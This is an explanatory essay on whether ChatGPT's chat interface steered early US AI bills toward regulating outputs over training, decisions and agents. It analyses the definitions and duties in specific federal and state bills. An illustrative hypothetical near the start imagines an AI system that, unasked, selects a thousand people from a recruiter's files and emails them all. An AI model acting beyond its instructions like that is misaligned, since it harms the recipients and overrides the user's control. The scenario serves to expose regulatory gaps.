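# How the chatbot interface shaped what early AI bills tried to regulate: United States, 2023–2024

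## What an AI bill can regulate, and why ChatGPT might have mattered

Between January 2023 and January 2025, members of the US Congress and state legislatures introduced hundreds of bills about artificial intelligence (AI). Some dealt with fake videos of election candidates, others with software that helps choose whom to hire, and others with building very large AI models. The wave began weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers typed questions and requests in fluent prose.

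One explanation for what the bills tried to regulate is based on that timing. Many legislators, like much of the public, first used modern AI by typing into a web page and getting text back. According to this explanation, they wrote rules for the output and gave less thought to how companies train models, AI's part in decisions about people, and systems that act on their own. The explanation is plausible but hard to test, because other events in those two years may also have shaped the bills.

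### The release and the legislative calendar

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 34 days before the 118th Congress opened on 3 January 2023. The National Conference of State Legislatures' *2023 Legislative Session Calendar* (2023) lists 43 of the 50 state legislatures as convening between 2 and 18 January. California's and Maine's had organised in December and returned on 4 January. The other five (Alabama, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Oklahoma) began between February and April.

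A few lawmakers used ChatGPT to draft legislation. LexisNexis' *ChatGPT Draws State Lawmakers' Attention to AI* (2023) describes a resolution that Representative Ted Lieu of California had ChatGPT write from a short prompt. It also describes a Massachusetts bill, SB 31, which according to its title was drafted with ChatGPT's help and would regulate models like it. But as of late March 2023, SB 31 appeared to be the only measure in the country that named ChatGPT. Lawmakers in at least 28 states had introduced AI measures by then, most of which would set up task forces, commissions or agencies.

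The technology behind ChatGPT was somewhat older than the product. According to its launch post, OpenAI (2022) built ChatGPT from a model in its GPT-3.5 series, which finished training early that year. OpenAI then trained the model further to hold a dialogue and offered it for free. If the release changed how legislators thought, access and presentation were a large part of the reason.

Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, give the mechanism its fullest statement. They treat the launch as a "focusing event", a term from political science for an event that pulls public attention onto an issue, and argue that the simple interface let people judge AI from first-hand use where earlier debate had been abstract. They also point out that DALL·E, OpenAI's earlier image generator, drew considerably less discussion, and DALL·E too worked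 from typed prompts. Their reasons for the difference are that text matters in more jobs than pictures do, that readers struggle to tell machine prose from human prose, and that Microsoft built ChatGPT's abilities into its own products. None of those is the box. Even for public attention, which is the easier thing to explain, the interface looks like one ingredient among several. (Their evidence is 3.8 million tweets, and people on Twitter are a poor sample of state senators.)

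### What a dead bill can tell

Most of the bills did not become law, which is true of most bills in Congress. The Congressional Record's *Interim Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2024) lists 10,458 bills introduced in 2023, and its *Final Resume of Congressional Activity* (2026) lists another 5,744 in 2024. The National Archives' *118th Congress* lists that Congress's public laws up to number 274, or about 1.7 laws for every hundred bills, and many of those laws named post offices. A bill that has not passed when a Congress ends dies, as the UCF library guide *Bills and Resolutions in Congress* explains, and a sponsor who still wants it must introduce it again.

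The rate understates how much bill language becomes law, because leaders fold some bills into larger packages. Among Senate bills that had moved beyond committee, the Center for Effective Lawmaking (2024) found that 36 became law this way in the 115th Congress (2017–2019) and 102 in the 117th (2021–2023). States also pass a far larger share of their bills than Congress does, averaging 28 per cent across all subjects in 2025, according to FiscalNote's *2025 state sessions recap*. AI bills did worse in 2023, their first big year, when 14 of the 191 that state legislators introduced became law, according to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025).

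The text of a bill is decent evidence of what its sponsor wanted to regulate, but weak evidence of what any company had to do. Bills that failed are as useful as bills that passed for studying what lawmakers had in mind. They still require some caution, because introducing a bill takes little effort, and a sponsor may do it to make a point or may copy the text from someone else.

### From training to sending: five regulated objects

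The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI model as a computer program, often created by learning from data, that takes inputs and produces outputs. An AI system combines one or more models with other parts, such as a user interface or a content filter. Generative AI is AI that produces new text, images, audio or video.

Training is the process by which a model learns. For a large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, the first and longest stage is learning to predict the next fragment of text across a body of writing that approaches the whole internet. OpenAI then added further stages. People wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and other people ranked alternative answers from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to build a second model that scored answers, then adjusted the first model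 to produce answers that scored higher. Deployment means putting the trained model to use. A prompt is the text a user types.

Suppose a company trains a language model. A recruiter at another firm opens a chat window and asks for an email inviting a candidate to an interview. The system writes the email. Then, without being asked, it picks a thousand people from the recruiter's files and sends the email to all of them.

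A legislator who dislikes this story can intervene at five points. Call the thing to which a bill attaches its duties its regulated object.

| What happens | Regulated object | What a bill might require |
|---|---|---|
| The company trains the model | The model and its training | Tests for dangerous abilities; a written safety plan |
| The recruiter and the system exchange messages | The conversation with the user | A notice that a machine is answering; protections for children |
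| The system writes the email | The output | A label or a hidden watermark on the text |
| The system picks a thousand people | A decision about people | A check for bias; an explanation or appeal for those left out |
| The system sends the email | An action | A person's approval before sending; a log; a cap on volume |

A bill aimed at one row can miss the others completely. Senator Pete Ricketts's Advisory for AI-Generated Content Act, for example, was aimed at the output. It would have required watermarks on AI-generated material that impersonates someone or that its maker passes off as original, according to Lenhart's (2023) summary in *Federal Legislative Proposals Pertaining to Generative AI (118th)*. Even a broader rule that covered every AI-written email would require only the label, so the system could send a thousand properly marked emails without breaking it.

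*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) calls California's SB 1047, from the 2024 session, the most prominent American proposal for regulating models as such. The bill would have covered any model, whatever its use, whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetical operations and, after an amendment, cost at least $100 million in computing. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning certain outcomes with mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and to submit plans for testing for these risks and reducing them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

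The choice of the thousand recipients falls under a different group of bills, which cover AI that decides or helps to decide who gets a job, a loan or a flat. These bills often place duties on the deployer (the recruiter's firm, which uses the system) as well as on the provider (the company that made it). The email could be accurate, polite and correctly labelled even if the selection of recipients was discriminatory.

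A ChatGPT user in early 2023 would not have seen the program send anything. It returned text to the screen, and the person copied it, sent it or threw it away. An AI agent, by contrast, pursues a goal through a series of actions with little human direction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that developers turn a language model into an agent by connecting it to tools such as a memory, a web browser and a computer interface through extra code known as scaffolding, which lets the model plan and carry out steps with much less oversight. The further a system can go without a person approving each step, the greater its autonomy.

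Although a conversation consists of outputs, harm can arise from the conversation as a whole. Over weeks, a user may come to depend on a chatbot, confide in it, or follow it into a delusion, even if no single message would look objectionable. A rule that evaluates messages one at a time is likely to miss this kind of harm.

Ball and Ramakrishnan divide the field differently, into laws triggered by models, by uses, and by the size of the company, and they prefer the last. Their scheme mainly concerns whom a law covers. A statute could cover only the largest developers and still attach its duties to outputs, training, or what staff do with a model before its release. Many bills also regulate more than one thing. Massachusetts SB 31, the bill with ChatGPT in its title, would have required watermarks on generated text, routine risk assessments, and disclosure of how the company designed the model.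 Classifying such a bill means deciding which duty is most important, and reasonable readers will sometimes disagree.

### The hypothesis and its rivals

ChatGPT may have led to more AI bills, and it may also have led legislators to choose outputs as the thing to regulate. There is fair evidence for the first claim. Hatz and colleagues surveyed about 500 elected officials of American counties, cities and townships in spring 2022 and about 500 again in spring 2023, and found that support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent. They say they cannot rule out other influences in that year. The increase does not show what the officials wanted regulated. When the survey asked about particular policies, majorities favoured auditing hiring software for bias and stricter requirements for AI in judicial decisions, both of which regulate decisions rather than outputs.

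The hypothesis is that the experience of typing a prompt and reading a reply led legislators in 2023 and 2024 to attach duties to outputs more often, and to training, decisions and actions less often, than they would have if the same models had reached the public in some other form. Nobody can observe what would have happened in that case, so the evidence has to be indirect.

Several findings would support the idea that the chatbot interface shaped early AI bills. Bills might define AI in terms of prompts and generated content, and their duties might cover only the output. The share of bills about generated content might jump after November 2022 by more than the earlier trend would predict, and sponsors might cite ChatGPT as the reason. The bills should also omit what a chat user cannot see. The omission of agents is harder to interpret, because agents were immature in 2023 and a legislator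 might have left them out simply because there was little yet to regulate.

Other findings would count against ChatGPT's influence. If the content bills of 2023 repeat the wording of bills from 2019, ChatGPT did not inspire that wording. If they mostly concern faked video and audio, the connection is loose, since ChatGPT produced only text at its release. Many bills on hiring, credit or training would also weaken the case, as would a lack of early bills on conversation itself, the most distinctive feature of a chatbot.

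Europe is an awkward case for the hypothesis. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021, with rules that depended on each system's purpose. *Lineage Entries*, by Lenhart, Adams and colleagues, describes how ChatGPT's arrival forced negotiators to fit in a technology with no fixed purpose. They ended up requiring technical documentation and a public summary of training content for general-purpose models, as well as evaluation and risk assessment for those with the greatest potential for harm. European lawmakers therefore responded to ChatGPT by moving towards regulating the underlying models. This shows that the interface alone does not determine what lawmakers regulate, though it does not refute the hypothesis for the United States, where lawmakers had no such draft to amend.

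At least five explanations besides ChatGPT could account for the American emphasis on content. Legislators were already worried about deepfakes, meaning AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that falsely show a real person, and the 2024 election made the worry more urgent. Sponsors could reintroduce or adapt older bills. Committees handle particular subjects, so a member who sits on an elections committee tends to write an AI bill about elections. Constitutional protection of free speech makes a narrow disclosure rule easier to defend in court than a broad ban, which encourages drafters to require labels. Many lawmakers also regretted acting too late on social media, which may have led them to focus on harmful content when they turned to AI. These explanations can all be true at once, and none of them rules out some effect from ChatGPT.

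### Which bills, and who chose them

The relevant bills come from the 118th Congress and the 2023 and 2024 state legislative sessions, with earlier bills for comparison. No single list includes them all, and the available collections miss different kinds of bills.

The broadest source for federal material is AGORA, an archive from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) describes it as covering most federal laws and regulations since 2020, proposed or enacted, that deal directly with AI. AGORA typically leaves out general laws that happen to apply to AI, and these can cover conduct that the AI bills don't. For example, rules on bulk commercial email might well apply to the thousand messages in the story above.

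The closest reading of content bills comes from Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watermarking*. They searched legislative trackers from the Brennan Center, NCSL and Public Citizen, along with European Union sources, for terms such as "watermark", "provenance", "deepfakes" and "synthetic content". After checking for relevance, they had 43 legislative documents, mostly American, from January 2022 to January 2025, of which seven had become law. This corpus is well suited to showing how content bills work, but it can't show how common they were because the search terms selected for bills about content.

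Anna Lenhart, a policy fellow at George Washington University and a former congressional aide, compiled her list of federal bills bearing on generative AI in August 2023 and last updated it that October. It covers topics from watermarks to licensing and biosecurity, but omits intellectual property, the semiconductor supply chain, media literacy, financial services and the workforce, so some bills on credit or employment will be missing. It usefully separates new bills from reintroduced ones, and Lenhart notes "no major changes related to generative AI" beside several of the reintroduced bills.

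Bills such as SB 1047 need separate attention because a search for watermarks and deepfakes would miss them. There is also legislation from earlier years to compare. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) counts 173 pieces of legislation in the 116th Congress that focused on AI or contained language about it. That Congress ended almost two years before ChatGPT appeared.

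## How the bills defined the technology

A bill's duties apply only to what its definitions cover. If a bill requires a label on everything that "generative AI" produces, its definition of generative AI determines which companies have to think about labels.

*Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) traces almost every legal definition of AI, enacted or proposed, to one of four sources. It finds that drafters reused whole definitions in laws with quite different goals. Copied wording is not evidence of ChatGPT's influence, but new wording might be, such as mentions of prompts, conversation, or a person on the other side of the screen.

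Some of the definitions that most closely describe ChatGPT would also cover AI agents.

### A bill written around one product

Senator Barry Finegold filed S.31, *An Act drafted with the help of ChatGPT*, in the Massachusetts Senate on 20 January 2023, seven weeks after OpenAI released the chatbot. ChatGPT appears in the bill's title, statement of purpose and main definition. The last section attributes any errors to the bill's "human authors" rather than the language model.

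The bill covers any "large-scale generative artificial intelligence model", which it defines as a machine learning model that has at least one billion parameters and generates "text or other forms of output, such as ChatGPT". Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and their count is a rough measure of its size. The bill defines a parameter more loosely, as any variable or value that controls the model's operation or output. Read literally, that definition might include a setting the user picks.

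Finegold's bill oddly gives ChatGPT as an example of a model. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed definitions in academic papers and in more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, then proposed their own. For the neural networks behind today's AI, they define the model as only the trained parameters and their architecture, and treat the interface as part of the system around it. By those definitions, ChatGPT is a system, and the model is the version of GPT-3.5 inside it. The bill's example is the product people could see rather than the model behind it, which clearly shows the interface's influence on the definition.

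The difference between a chatbot service and its underlying model can matter. Sun and colleagues write that Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.5. The authority let the service return after OpenAI added disclosures. The disclosures changed the service, but the model may have kept what it had learned from the data.

In S.31 the confusion does little to narrow the bill, because the definition does not require a prompt, a user or a conversation. It would cover a large enough language model inside any product. The duties are also much wider than the title suggests. Only one of the six "operating standards" is about output. To prevent plagiarism, companies would have to give all generated text a distinctive watermark, or offer users a way to check whether the model had produced a passage. (The watermark applies only to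 text, although the definition covers other outputs.)

Another standard forbids using the model to discriminate. Three standards deal with data. Companies would have to take reasonable security measures to protect the data of people whose information was used in training, get informed consent before collecting, using or disclosing anyone's data, and delete or de-identify data they no longer need. The last standard requires regular risk assessments covering design, development and use. Companies would also have to register with the state attorney general and describe their training data, their design process and the model's intended use. The attorney general would keep a public registry.

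The consent rule concerns training, and it could have been the hardest duty to meet for a model that learned from much of the public internet. So the bill most openly inspired by ChatGPT is only partly about content. Because ChatGPT helped draft the bill, its list of duties may partly reflect the sort of text ChatGPT produced when asked for AI legislation, and only partly Finegold's own priorities. AGORA's *Massachusetts Bill S. 31* (2023) lists the bill as proposed but not enacted.

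### Prompts "provided by a person"

The federal bill whose wording comes closest to the experience of using ChatGPT is *A bill to waive immunity under section 230 of the Communications Act*. According to its official summary, Section 230 generally protects online services and their users from legal responsibility for content that a third party provides. If a member of a social network posts a libel, the person it harms can usually sue the member but not the network. A chatbot's answer is harder to classify because the user supplies the question but the company's model writes the reply.

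Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the U.S. Senate's *S. 1993* (2023) in June 2023. The bill would stop providers from using Section 230 immunity to defeat a civil claim or criminal charge if the underlying conduct involved "the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence". Providers would keep their immunity for removing objectionable material in good faith. The bill does not require labelling, testing or registration, and it leaves the courts to decide whether a provider is liable.

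The immunity may not have covered chatbot output in the first place. One witness told the Senate Commerce Committee that what ChatGPT or Claude produces is not the content of "another", because the company behind the chatbot is largely responsible for creating it. The witness still wanted Congress to settle the point before lower courts stretched the immunity further than the statute's text allows.

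S.1993 defines generative AI as an AI system that can produce new writing, pictures, sound or other material "based on prompts or other forms of data provided by a person". The definition nearly describes the ChatGPT page, where a person types and gets new material back. It might seem to exclude an agent that runs overnight with nobody typing.

The bill's definition probably doesn't exclude agents built on language models. It depends on what a system is capable of, and such an agent can still answer prompts even if it is running without them. The phrase "other forms of data" is also broad, and "person" in federal statutes ordinarily includes companies, so a feed from a firm's stock database might well count as data provided by a person.

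Opponents complained that the definition was too broad. The R Street Institute and other signers of a coalition letter said it would cover predictive text, autocorrect and potentially spellchecking. This reading fits the bill's wording, and the bill has no definition of "artificial intelligence system" to narrow it, though opponents have a reason to exaggerate how much a definition they dislike would cover.

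The bill's effect on agents is limited because Section 230 concerns responsibility for information. If an agent ordered the wrong goods or deleted a customer's files, Section 230 would seldom block the resulting claim even without the bill.

### Content bills that defined AI as content

Senator Ricketts's watermarking bill, the U.S. Senate's *Advisory for AI-Generated Content Act* (S.2765, 2023), defines "AI-generated material" as "artificial intelligence technology that can produce various types of content". This definition is badly wrong because it confuses the material with the technology that produces it.

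If the definition is substituted into the operative sentence, the bill forbids creating certain *technology* without a watermark. Read literally, the "AI-generating entity" that must comply is the company that builds an image generator, and the person who uses it to fake a photograph of a senator may not be covered. A court would probably avoid this result by reading "material" in its ordinary sense. The drafters seem to have attached a stock description of generative AI to the wrong term.

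The bill also never defines artificial intelligence. Lenhart points out that it could therefore cover any automated processing, and wonders whether it would apply to software that adjusts the lighting in a photo. Six of the bills that Fábrega and colleagues collected don't define the term either. A state bill in their collection, A 3050, defines "AI-generating entity" in almost the same words as Ricketts's bill, so one drafter may have copied from the other, or both from a third text.

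One bill in that collection, S 1044, defines AI as technology or tools that "use predictive algorithms to create new content". That definition excludes software that scores loan applicants. Few people would have described the whole field this way before 2022.

Drafters who defined AI as programs that make content were probably thinking of the products of 2022 and 2023. But the collection contains only bills about generated content, and a drafter who wants to regulate only fake images has little reason to define AI more broadly.

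### Utah's requirement of interaction

Utah enacted a definition of generative AI that requires the system to interact with a person. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024), or SB 149, which took effect on 1 May 2024, defines generative AI as an artificial system that is trained on data, "interacts with a person using text, audio, or visual communication", and generates unscripted outputs resembling a human's "with limited or no human oversight".

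S.1993 defines the technology by a system's capabilities, whereas Utah's text defines it by what the system does. An agent that deals only with other computers therefore seems to fall outside Utah's definition, but the same agent seems to be covered if it emails a clerk at a supplier.

The main duties are about disclosure. In activities covered by the laws that Utah's consumer protection division enforces, a person who uses generative AI to interact with someone must disclose this if asked. Members of licensed occupations must disclose it without being asked, at the start of a spoken exchange or before a written one. The division can impose fines of up to $2,500 per violation.

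Utah's SB 149 also covers actions taken by AI. A business cannot defend itself against a consumer protection claim by arguing that generative AI "undertook the violative act". A separate criminal provision covers anyone who "intentionally prompts or otherwise causes" generative AI to commit an offence. Legislators evidently considered that AI might do more than talk, but they kept humans responsible and put no limits on what the system itself may do.

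For the new Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and its programme for testing AI products, the same act defines "artificial intelligence" much more broadly, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. The drafters thus had general wording available, but wrote something closer to a chatbot for the disclosure rules. A simpler explanation than the influence of the chatbot interface is that a rule about telling people they are talking to a machine has to cover machines that people talk to. The narrower definition therefore does not by itself show that the interface influenced the drafters, and the more important question is why legislators chose to require this disclosure.

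A year later Utah moved closer still to the chatbot. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025), or SB 226, repealed the 2024 definition from 7 May 2025. Generative AI must now be "designed to simulate human conversation with a consumer". The duties shrank as well:

- A customer must make a clear and unambiguous request before a business has to disclose that it is using AI.
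- Licensed professionals must volunteer the information only in "high-risk" interactions, such as those that collect health data or give legal or medical advice.
- A business is safe from enforcement of the disclosure rules if its AI identifies itself at the outset and throughout the interaction.

*Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (Gluck, 2025) describes this as a narrowing of the 2024 act and notes that the governor signed a separate law on mental health chatbots at about the same time. SB 226 also postponed the expiry of the policy act, which contains the broader definition, from May 2025 to July 2027.

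### What Congress had already written

The first definition of AI in federal law mentioned agents more than four years before ChatGPT's release, so later drafters who wanted to regulate agents could use existing vocabulary. The definition appears in the defence authorisation act of August 2018 and has five overlapping parts. One covers systems that perform tasks in unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight". Another covers systems built to behave rationally, including an "intelligent software agent or embodied robot" that pursues its goals by planning, making decisions and acting. Adams and colleagues explain that this part draws on a long-standing textbook account of AI as the study of rational agents.

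A second federal definition dropped that language. In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted a two-sentence definition of an AI system. The first sentence described a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. The second added that AI systems operate "with varying levels of autonomy". In a law of 1 January 2021, Congress copied the first sentence almost unchanged and left out the second. Section 9401(3) of title 15, in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024), covers machine-based systems that can, for objectives a human has defined, "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Instead of mentioning autonomy, Congress described how such systems turn what they perceive into models and use these to "formulate options for information or action".

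Many federal AI bills rely on one or both of these definitions. Congress wrote section 9401 almost two years before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT can't be the reason the section doesn't mention autonomy.

Nathan Walker, a legal educator whose commentary appears in the collection by Lenhart and colleagues, thinks the definition's most notable omission is the word "generate", but allows that it may cover generative AI anyway because prediction underlies generation. Walker also objects to "human-defined objectives", arguing that agents increasingly set their own aims. This second objection seems less serious as a question of coverage, because a person usually gives an agent its overall goal, even if the agent works out the steps.

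ChatGPT's influence is easier to see in the OECD's revised definition of AI, from November 2023. The new text adds "content" to the list of outputs, alongside predictions, recommendations and decisions, and allows for objectives that are "explicit or implicit". Adams and colleagues attribute the push for such changes to ChatGPT and the generative products that followed. But the OECD kept decisions on the list and kept the reference to autonomy. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 still made high-risk decisions about people its main target, though it borrowed the revised wording and named content first among the outputs.

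Other drafters in the same period referred to autonomy or action. S.3312, a bill in the 2023–2025 U.S. Congress, covers systems that generate content, predictions, recommendations or decisions and operate with "varying levels of adaptability and autonomy". California's SB 942, on labelling generated content, also refers to autonomy in its definition of AI. Of the 2023 state laws listed in Stateline's *What is artificial intelligence?*, Connecticut's repeats the 2018 phrase about human oversight, while Texas's describes systems that interpret information "to take an action or actions" and adapt by analysing how their earlier actions affected the environment. The Texas definition, from the first legislative year after ChatGPT's release, is close to a definition of an agent. However, it appeared in a law setting up a study group, and Connecticut's law concerned the state's own systems.

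A definition broad enough to cover agents may also cover devices that are not AI. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Weitzel, 2025) examined a hundred legal definitions from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies, and concluded that a quarter of the jurisdictions used wording that would treat a sundial as AI.

### Four systems and eight definitions

Four example systems help show how the bills' definitions differ. The first is a chatbot like ChatGPT in early 2023, with well over a billion parameters. The second is a small program that learned from a company's past hiring to score résumés. The third draws pictures from typed descriptions. The fourth is an agent built on a large language model. Each night it checks a warehouse's stock and orders whatever is running low through a supplier's software. It follows instructions a manager wrote months ago and doesn't communicate with anyone.

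| Definition | Chatbot | Résumé screener | Image generator | Scheduled agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence act, 2018 | Yes | Yes; it learns from data | Yes | Yes; names software agents |
| 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), 2021 | Probably; no mention of generating | Yes | Probably, for the same reason | Yes; it makes decisions |
| Massachusetts S.31, 2023 | Yes | No; too small | Yes, if large enough | Yes, through its model |
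| S.1993, 2023 | Yes | No; a score is not new media | Yes | Probably; it *can* answer prompts |
| S.2765, 2023 | Yes | Probably not | Yes | Probably; it can write text |
| S.3312, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes; mentions autonomy |
| Utah SB 149, 2024 | Yes | Probably not | Probably | No, unless it contacts people |
| Utah SB 226, 2025 | Yes, if built for consumers | No | Probably not | No |

Courts have not settled these readings, and a lawyer could dispute several of them. For example, the "probably" in the S.1993 row depends on giving full weight to the word "capable".

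The résumé screener separates the definitions more sharply than the agent does. The two older federal definitions and S.3312 easily cover it, while the definitions written for generative AI mostly do not, as one would expect if attention had moved from decisions to content. But if the vendor replaced the small program with a large language model, S.31 would cover the screener, and S.1993 and S.2765 probably would too, even though the recruiter would see the same list of scores. All three depend on what the underlying technology is or can do.

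The influence of the prompt-and-answer product is clearest in Utah's two definitions and in S.1993, which refers to prompts from a person. S.31 names the product but describes a model. S.2765 lists text first among the types of content, but the list would fit an image generator equally well, and the duty it imposes concerns impersonation and passing off.

Only Utah's definition clearly excludes the scheduled agent. Most of the others would cover it, some by design and some because the drafter described what a model can do without considering how people would use it. If early AI bills neglected agents, their definitions are only a small part of the reason.

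If the agent misread a stock count and ordered ten thousand pallets of printer paper, neither S.31 nor S.2765 would have required a person to approve the order first. S.31 would have required the company to carry out regular risk assessments and to watermark the text of the order or give the supplier a way to check where it came from. S.2765 would have required a watermark only if the order impersonated someone or the company passed it off as original work.

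## What the content bills required

Bills that required disclosure of AI-made content had to set out who must disclose it and what kinds of material the rule covered. The material covered is a useful test of ChatGPT's influence, because the chatbot produced only text at first. Some bills covered text, but others, including California's main labelling law, imposed duties only on images, video and audio.

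### Who adds the label

Fábrega and colleagues analysed a collection of 43 legislative documents: 32 state bills and laws from 18 states, ten federal ones, and the EU's AI Act. Their search terms, such as "watermark", favoured bills about labels, so the collection can't show how common content bills were. It also leaves out some important bans, including two California laws on election deepfakes. The American bills come from a two-year window, which rules out a comparison with the years before ChatGPT.

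Two of the researchers tagged passages in 31 documents with codes, such as one for a demand that providers add watermarks. They worked in six rounds, settled on 56 codes, and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.86. Kappa measures agreement between two people, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement, so other careful readers would probably sort these bills in a similar way.

The researchers found three recurring patterns.

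| What the document requires | Number |
|---|---|
| Users of AI must disclose it | 25 |
| Providers must add disclosures to what their systems produce | 8 |
| Agencies must develop standards | 4 |
| Provider disclosures and agency standards | 5 |
| All three | 1 |

26 documents put a duty on users and 14 put one on providers. Only the EU's AI Act does both, so every American bill in the collection that required disclosure put the duty on just one of the two groups.

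The bills that put the duty on users all applied to a particular setting, most often elections and political advertising, which 17 bills covered, while the provider bills applied to AI output in general. A legislator could require a campaign to label a faked photograph in its advertisement without having any view about chatbots. The provider bills are much closer to the hypothesis because they attach the duty to whatever the system returns to the person using it. They make up only a third of the collection, even though it should favour them.

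The bills also differed in what triggered the duty. In 17, any use of AI was enough. Eight required substantial use but did little to define "substantial." Five applied if AI had changed the meaning a viewer would take from the material, and ten applied if fake content would pass as real. Three did not define the material. The test of passing as real suits a fake recording, which purports to show something that happened, but it is harder to apply to an essay or an email unless the text is a forged document or quotation.

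Seven of the 43 documents became law. One is the EU's AI Act, and four are state laws from California, Colorado, Utah and Wisconsin that require disclosure in election material. Florida's law is about standards, and California's SB 942 is the only American law in the collection that requires AI providers to label their output. Most of the other 36 died when their sessions ended. Louisiana's legislature passed a bill, but the governor vetoed it, citing the First Amendment and a need for more study. Many of the measures were mild even as drafted, and 22 documents mention no penalty for violations.

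### Two federal bills that covered a chatbot's replies

The published counts do not separate bills that cover text from those that cover only pictures and sound, so telling them apart requires reading the bills.

Representative Ritchie Torres of New York introduced the AI Disclosure Act, H.R.3831, in June 2023. It would have required generative AI to include the sentence "Disclaimer: this output has been generated by artificial intelligence" on any output. Fábrega and colleagues call it the least specific bill in their collection because it does not explain where or how the sentence should appear. The bill covers every medium, but its label makes most sense for text that a person reads on a screen. A chatbot could print the sentence under each reply. It is much less clear where the sentence would go in a melody, or in a computer program, which might stop working if a line of English appeared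 in the wrong place.

The clearest sign of the interface in any of the labelling bills is in the U.S. Senate's *AI Labeling Act of 2023* (2023), S.2691, which Senators Brian Schatz and John Kennedy introduced that July. It has a separate clause for text, "including through an artificial intelligence chatbot", and defines such a chatbot as a generative AI system that people use through "an interface that approximates or simulates conversation". The definition does not depend on what the model can do or how a company trained it. Two products built on the same model could fall on different sides of the line if only one of them had a chat window. (The line has little effect in practice, since the clause covers AI-generated text from other systems too.)

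Schatz's bill also differed from most of the bills in the collection by putting the burden on companies. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill targets labels and disclosures on AI products* quotes Schatz as saying that it "puts the onus where it belongs — on companies, not consumers". Developers would have had to take reasonable steps, such as using contracts, to stop others from using their systems without the labels, and to cut off users they had reason to believe were removing the labels. Companies that licensed the systems would have had similar duties. The Federal Trade Commission would have enforced these requirements.

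The bill oddly places its main duty on "each generative artificial intelligence system" rather than on a company, even though software cannot comply with a law by itself. It also covers only content where AI "materially alters the meaning or significance" that a reasonable person would take from it. This wording suits an edited photograph better than a chatbot's answer, which has no earlier version to alter. A court would probably still apply the clause to chatbots because the bill expressly mentions them, but the general test seems to come from concern about doctored media.

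Even here, the requirements were lighter for text than for images, video and audio. An AI-generated image, video or audio file would have needed a visible or audible notice, plus metadata (information stored with the file) recording which tool made it and when. Text would have needed only the notice. A working group would have had to write technical standards to help online platforms detect AI-generated images, video and audio, but only "recommendations" for detecting text.

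The bill died with the 118th Congress, and senators brought back a version of it in 2026. The U.S. Senate's *AI Labeling Act of 2026* (2026) corrects the earlier mistake by putting the duty on "each provider", but it covers a narrower range of material. According to Music Business Worldwide's *US senators revive bill that would force AI-generated audio, video and images*, the label would apply to audio, video and images, while a working group studied other formats, including text. The 2023 bill had contained the most explicit requirement that chatbots label their replies, but the 2026 version dropped it, though far more people were using chatbots by then.

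### Federal bills about pictures and voices

Two of the best-known election bills from 2023 did not cover text. The REAL Political Advertisements Act, which Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced as S.1596 in May, would have required a statement in political advertisements containing images or video footage made with generative AI, but not in a radio advertisement that used a cloned voice. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, S.2770, introduced in September with sponsors from both parties, would have banned knowingly distributing deceptive AI-generated images, audio or video of candidates for federal office. It made exceptions for satire and for news coverage that makes clear the material may not be authentic. A candidate depicted in prohibited material could have sued for damages or a court order to stop its distribution.

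If a campaign used a chatbot to write voters a letter attributing an invented racist remark to the opposing candidate, neither bill would apply. If it instead generated a recording of the candidate making the same remark, S.2770 would apply. The distinction is defensible because people have long known that anyone can write a false quotation, and libel law already deals with some of them, whereas many people still treat a recording as proof. But this is a concern about fake evidence, which a legislator could have had without ever using ChatGPT.

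The COPIED Act, S.4674, followed in July 2024 and covers text along with other media. Its full name refers to "edited and deepfaked media". It provides for labels showing where content came from, prohibits removing them, and calls for government standards. Fábrega and colleagues note that the bill covers content that algorithms have "wholly generated" or "significantly modified", and that it takes its definition of AI from the 2021 federal statute, which predates ChatGPT.

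The COPIED Act would also generally bar companies from knowingly training AI on work carrying one of these labels unless the owner consented. The bill covers text partly because journalists and authors own text and might want to control how companies use it, so a bill's coverage of text does not by itself show that its drafters were thinking about a chatbot's answers.

### How California's labelling law dropped text

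Senator Josh Becker's SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act, became law in September 2024. It is the best case for studying this choice because some of its earlier wording survives.

Among other duties, the statute requires providers to put a hidden label, which it calls a latent disclosure, in material their systems create, and to offer the public a free tool for checking whether their own system made a given item. In the version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, the tool had to work for "text, image, video, audio, or multimedia content". Under that version, a teacher might have been able to paste in a student's essay and check whether a particular company's chatbot had written it.

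A later draft of the *California AI Transparency Act* dropped that wording and would have let users add a visible label to "image, video, audio, or other digital content", a phrase that might still have included text. The enacted statute limits the visible label to images, video, audio and combinations of them. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* confirms that the same limit applies across the labelling and detection duties, although the definition of a generative AI system does include systems that produce text. A popular chatbot that produced only text would therefore meet the act's definition, but its provider would have no output to label.

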